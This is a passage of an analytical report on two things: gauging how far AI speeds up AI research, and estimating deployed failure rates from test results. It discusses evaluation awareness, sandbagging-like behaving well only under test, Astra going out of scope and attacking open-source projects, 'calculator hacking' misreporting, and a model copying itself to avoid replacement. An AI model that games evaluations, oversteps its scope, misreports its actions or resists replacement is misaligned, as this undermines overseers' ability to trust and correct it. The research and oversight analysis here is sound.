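METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Better ideas, more staff or an unusually slow baseline period could still explain part of the change. METR's researchers also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

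The timing also complicates the idea that AI now causes most of the acceleration. METR measures the faster trend from October 2025, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration late that year. If AI is now the main cause, its contribution must have grown as the other factors faded. This is possible, since AI use at Anthropic rose quickly in 2026, but a single slope fitted to the whole year cannot show whether it happened.

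If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, as METR thinks, then AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that progress would be 1.75 times as fast if AI made staff work four times as fast. The gain is smaller because research also needs computing power for experiments. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of work, staff would have to work nearly four times as fast for progress to be 1.7 times as fast. The Redwood author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing a fourfold speed-up at the time of writing. Either AI became much more helpful afterwards, or it explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or Redwood's conversion is wrong.

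The best public figure on staff output is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) showed that, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good and concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa says this is a personal opinion and that others at METR disagree. Under Redwood's conversion, doubling output would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

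Anthropic could test the causal claim by randomly assigning comparable research projects to teams with and without its latest models and measuring how long each team takes to reach the same result. If the teams with AI were only 1.5 times as fast, then by Redwood's conversion, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, far less than METR's 1.7. The experiment would be expensive and would miss benefits that accumulate across projects, but it would be better evidence than staff surveys, because METR has found that staff's impressions of their own speed are poorly calibrated.

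The policy requires less proof than this, since Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling. That standard is sensible for an early warning, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that AI was not responsible and that extra safeguards could wait.

### Expecting the acceleration to continue

Anthropic has good reason to rely on expectations. In its filing, the company warned that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", and it disclosed on 2 November that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. In the twelve-system example with two months of scatter, if progress doubled overnight, about six months would pass before the estimated change reached two standard errors. In that time, the company would have made as much progress as it would in a year at the old rate.

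Forecasting further acceleration requires different evidence from measuring it. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Not finding a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists, particularly when AI has not yet taken over the hardest parts of training. Several forecasters failed to foresee the acceleration of 2026. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

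The natural check, as with time-horizon forecasts, is to record predictions and compare them with later models. Six months after a forecast, progress at 1.9 times the old pace would be ahead of progress at the old pace by 5.4 months' worth of old-rate progress, so a few new models could distinguish the two. Confirming that the pace was still rising would take longer. If it rose steadily from 1.9 to 2.5 over those six months, the models would be only 1.8 months' worth ahead of a constant 1.9, which is less than the scatter of a single score in the example.

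Anthropic has not given outsiders a way to check its forecast against later results. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Without a date or a number, almost any later result would be consistent with the determination. Anthropic could deposit its forecast with an outside reviewer now and publish it once the models are out, when it would be much less useful to competitors.

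### What redaction keeps from outsiders

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's reason was that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

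There was a serious reason for the redactions. Detailed estimates of which algorithms bring the most progress could help competitors build more capable systems, which is the outcome the threshold is supposed to warn about. But the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which a sceptic would need to test the second and third claims. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

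Even for the first claim, outsiders can do little more than re-analyse published scores, because they cannot rerun the internal benchmarks or test the unreleased models that are evidence against a one-time jump. Even METR did not have unrestricted access to those models. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

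Trust in METR can fill part of the gap. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might cause it to lose future access. That gives METR some reason to be lenient, though its criticism of the August report suggests that it was not very lenient here.

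Anthropic could publish the results of several statistical checks while revealing few secrets and nothing about how it trains its models. It could release the residuals from a single-line fit with the benchmark names removed, the slope ratio at every possible breakpoint, and the share of simulated data sets that produced a ratio as large as the real one. A second team could run the checks on the private data under a plan fixed in advance and publish only the results.

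### Audits required by law

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How well an audit can check a threshold like Anthropic's will depend on the data the auditor receives. With the finished risk reports, an auditor could catch a discrepancy like the one between the public and private versions in August. To test for a change in slope, the auditor would also need benchmark results and dates for every model, including unreleased ones, and a record of the analyses that Anthropic tried and rejected. To test the causal claim, the auditor would also need data on staff, computing power and AI use.

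An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. The policy defines the threshold by what is "plausible" or "likely", and leaves the index, the breakpoint and the acceptable margin of error to Anthropic's judgment. A company could follow such a definition faithfully without ever testing whether one straight line fits its data just as well, and an audit that checked only whether the company had followed its own policy would not detect the missing test. The auditor could check the statistics only if the law or the policy required the company to name its statistical model in advance and report how it performed.

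## From test conditions to actual use

Developers measure failure rates before release, but the harm depends on the failure rates in use. Estimating the rates in use from the test results requires an assumption that no analysis of those results can check.

### One failure rate or two

Let y₁, …, yₙ be the results of n tests and z₁, …, z_N the results of N real conversations, with 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The usual analysis assumes that a single rate θ governs both:

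y_i | θ ~ Bernoulli(θ) and z_j | θ ~ Bernoulli(θ), all independent given θ.

Under this assumption the two sets are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a test with a real conversation would not change the probability of the results. The forecast for actual use is then the usual posterior predictive distribution, applied to real conversations instead of a repeat of the test.

Suppose instead that tests have a failure rate θ_test and real conversations have a rate θ_use. The forecast becomes

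p(z | y) = ∫∫ p(z | θ_use) p(θ_use | θ_test) p(θ_test | y) dθ_test dθ_use.

The test results affect only the last factor, so the middle factor, which links the two rates, has to come from somewhere else. One analyst may assume that the rates are equal, and another that the rate in use is ten times as high. If both start from the same prior for θ_test, their models give the test results the same probability, and every posterior predictive check, residual plot and leave-one-out score on those results will be the same for both. Holding out some of the tests doesn't help, because the held-out tests also have the rate θ_test.

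### Tests that the system recognises

Suppose a system produces no failures in 3,000 independent tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below about 0.1%. But suppose it recognises 90% of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those, whatever it does elsewhere. Only the other 300 tests are informative about its usual conduct, and the bound rises to about 1%. If the system recognises a share r of the tests, then

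θ_test = (1 − r) θ_use,

and the bound on θ_use is about 3/(n(1 − r)). This assumes that the system recognises tests at random. If it recognises the most dangerous requests most easily, the remaining 300 tests will be mostly mild ones, and even 1% will be too optimistic.

Estimates of r depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled as evaluations 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in six groups of traditional evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 raised the subject much less often unprompted. In tests for scheming, it reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment evaluation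 in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

If r were 26.8%, about 2,200 of the 3,000 clean tests would be informative, and the bound would be 0.14%. GPT-5.2 identified 99.99% of the scheming tests when asked, and an r that high would leave less than one informative test and no useful bound. Neither figure measures r itself, which is the share of tests in which the system behaves well because it recognizes the test.

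*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well 12 AI systems could tell test transcripts from real ones, using 746 transcripts. The systems' AUROC, the probability that a system rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest system from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The systems may be responding partly to writing style. In a separate experiment, the identity of the AI system that wrote the real transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, and every judge rated one Claude model's transcripts as the most like real use.

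Models also seem to recognise tests more often as training progresses. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions from one training run. Apollo later found explicit reasoning about being evaluated in 50.6% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's system card. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

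A system can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, and the classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information affects what the model does.

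### Effects of recognition on behaviour

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The best way to measure the effect is to suppress the awareness and repeat the test. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features related to evaluation awareness. Explicit awareness fell from 80% of cases to between 0 and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing features may also disrupt a model in other ways, which could explain some of the rise. Even so, an increase of one percentage point would be ten times the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean tests.

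Recognizing a test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 samples (12%), in some cases by attacking open-source software projects. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra goes out of scope only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the 12% rate overstates the danger. But AISI also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' systems wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

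### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make tests resemble actual use with a method called deployment simulation. They take real conversations with an earlier system, remove the last response from each, and have the new system write another. An automated grader then counts each kind of misbehaviour in the new responses, and these counts serve as the forecast. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new system, so researchers can compare the forecast with the outcome.

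In the main trial, the team used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations in March.

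The published rates also allow a comparison with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The other uses failure rates on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier systems misbehave. It converts those rates into rates in actual use by fitting a line to the results of three earlier systems.

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Kinds of misbehaviour | Median error | Largest error | Too low | Too high |
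|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 20 | 1.5-fold | 21-fold | 12 | 7 |
| Same rates as GPT-5.2 | 20 | 1.5-fold | about 5-fold | 13 | 7 |
| Challenging prompts, converted | 9 | 1.9-fold | over 30-fold | 7 | 2 |

The simulation's worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the system uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2. The forecast for fabricated facts was also too low, at 127 compared with 322. Twelve of the 19 misses were underestimates, which could easily be chance, but whether a forecast is too low or too high matters for safety. The forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content add up to 222 cases per 100,000, and the real rates to 312.

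The simulation did not beat a forecast of no change on the score the team had registered. Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast on eight of them. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on cases chosen because they changed, and nobody knows in advance which cases those will be. This resembles the mistake of scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes.

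The simulation compares more favourably with challenging prompts. In 20 of 27 cases across three releases, it correctly predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common, compared with 16 for the challenging prompts. Among the larger changes, the simulation got the direction wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

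To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' requests are the same, so any gap between the simulated and real rates must come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from that environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects a difference in how the software generated responses, which it has since corrected.

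Outsiders can use the method with public data, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues used three GPT-5 models to replay 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations.

Replaying chats also makes tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed chats as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real chats. Agents are harder to simulate, because another AI system has to invent the responses from files, websites and other tools. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with Astra, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and its predecessor received 73. The reduction was slightly larger among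 tasks where neither system mentioned being evaluated, so explicit awareness doesn't explain it. Both counts come from simulations, and OpenAI doesn't compare them with Astra's conduct in actual use.

### Real conversations as held-out data

Monitoring after release provides held-out data from actual use, which tests cannot. In the example with 3,000 clean tests, suppose the real failure rate is 1% and the developer grades 1,000 real conversations, finding about ten failures. Under a model with a uniform prior and one failure rate shared by tests and real conversations, the chance of ten or more failures is about one in a million, so the check would reject the assumption that the two are exchangeable. A developer could run this check during a limited release, although the first users may differ from later ones.

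Detecting rare failures takes far more data. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in the 700,000 conversations and assumed that their audit would find any that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, they could expect to detect any new behaviour with a rate above 0.00286%. A behaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion responses.

Comparisons from past releases can also help estimate how θ_test relates to θ_use. In a simple model, the logarithm of the ratio of real to forecast rates is normally distributed. In the GPT-5.4 data, the geometric mean of this ratio was 1.5, and the model's 95% range for another kind of misbehaviour runs from about 0.3 to 8 times the forecast. Calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times its forecast rate, fails a check on this model. If twenty values are drawn from a normal distribution, the largest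 lies as many standard deviations above their mean as calculator hacking does in fewer than one in a thousand samples. A distribution with heavier tails would be safer, but its width would still be uncertain because all twenty errors come from one release and one simulator.

### Logs, graders and changing users

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list obstacles to monitoring that they gathered for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers. They report what practitioners find difficult and don't measure how much each obstacle matters, but several of the obstacles affect the use of real conversations as held-out data.

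Developers may not have complete logs, because parts of an AI system often run on different servers. Privacy commitments can also prevent a company from sharing the logs it has. OpenAI's comparison left out business customers, programmers who use its models through their own software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The measured errors therefore apply only to ordinary ChatGPT use, and misbehaviour could be more common elsewhere.

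Someone also has to grade the logs. Reliable labels are often late, expensive or unavailable, and human reviewers can't keep up with a large system. Using the same automated grader before and after release makes the two failure rates comparable, but it can hide an error that affects both. If the grader misses half of all failures in each setting, the forecast can look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high as predicted. As with test results, having people grade a random sample would help reveal the error.

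Users and systems change too. In the OpenAI data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more between weeks of one system's deployment than between successive systems, although changes to the system's instructions may account for some of this. Developers also intervene when monitoring finds a problem. If they fix a fault in the first week, the rate for the month falls, and a forecast that would otherwise have been accurate looks too high. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the measurement of drift. A dated log of every change would at least let analysts compare periods in which the system stayed the same.

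### Bounds from imperfect tests

Tests don't have to match use exactly to be informative. If a developer can defend a limit k on the ratio θ_use/θ_test, then n tests without a failure bound the failure rate in use at about 3k/n. Even with k = 21, the worst ratio for GPT-5.4, 300,000 replayed conversations without a failure would bound the rate at about 0.02%. The developer would still have to justify applying a ratio from past releases to the new system, which is easier if the users, tools and instructions are similar.

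Tests that are harder than ordinary use can justify a k below 1. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, and its failure rate for that category in actual use was 11.4 per 100,000, or about 0.01%. The test result was good evidence that failures would be uncommon, but it was a mistake to convert it into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000.

*Deployment Awareness* argues that a system's ability to recognise most, but not all, evaluations is less dangerous than it seems. A system that recognises 99% of 3,000 tests would mistake about 30 of them for real use. If it misbehaves in one in ten situations that it believes are real, the chance of at least one failure in those 30 tests is 96%. If it misbehaves in one in a thousand, the chance is only 3%. The argument is sound for frequent misbehaviour, but the tests give little protection against a system that waits for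 a rare opportunity.

### Questionnaires and agents

Running more tests narrows the uncertainty about θ_test, but this helps little if the tests measure something other than how the model behaves in actual use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make this objection to tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Researchers often treat the answers as evidence about safety in general, including the safety of agents built on the same model.

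In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow, and must answer whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at such a company would have to work out the same facts from a stream of emails, documents and irrelevant chat, and nobody would ask it to choose whether to copy itself. It would act through a long series of commands, each of which might look harmless, and respond to the result of each one. Its scaffold would also give it memory and prompt it to plan. The questionnaire therefore differs from the job in inputs, available actions, interaction and internal processing.

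Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. They also cite a study in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. They call the evidence preliminary and the size of the difference an open question.

A million questionnaire answers without a harmful choice would put the rate of harmful answers below about 0.0003%, but the agent's rate of harmful actions could still be 5%. The two rates might be closely related, and researchers could test this by giving many agents both the questionnaire and realistic tasks. Psychologists require similar evidence for an extraversion questionnaire, whose scores must correlate with how outgoing people are in everyday life. The AI researchers would also need to vary the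 scaffold, because other companies can put a released model into scaffolds its developer never tested, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out.
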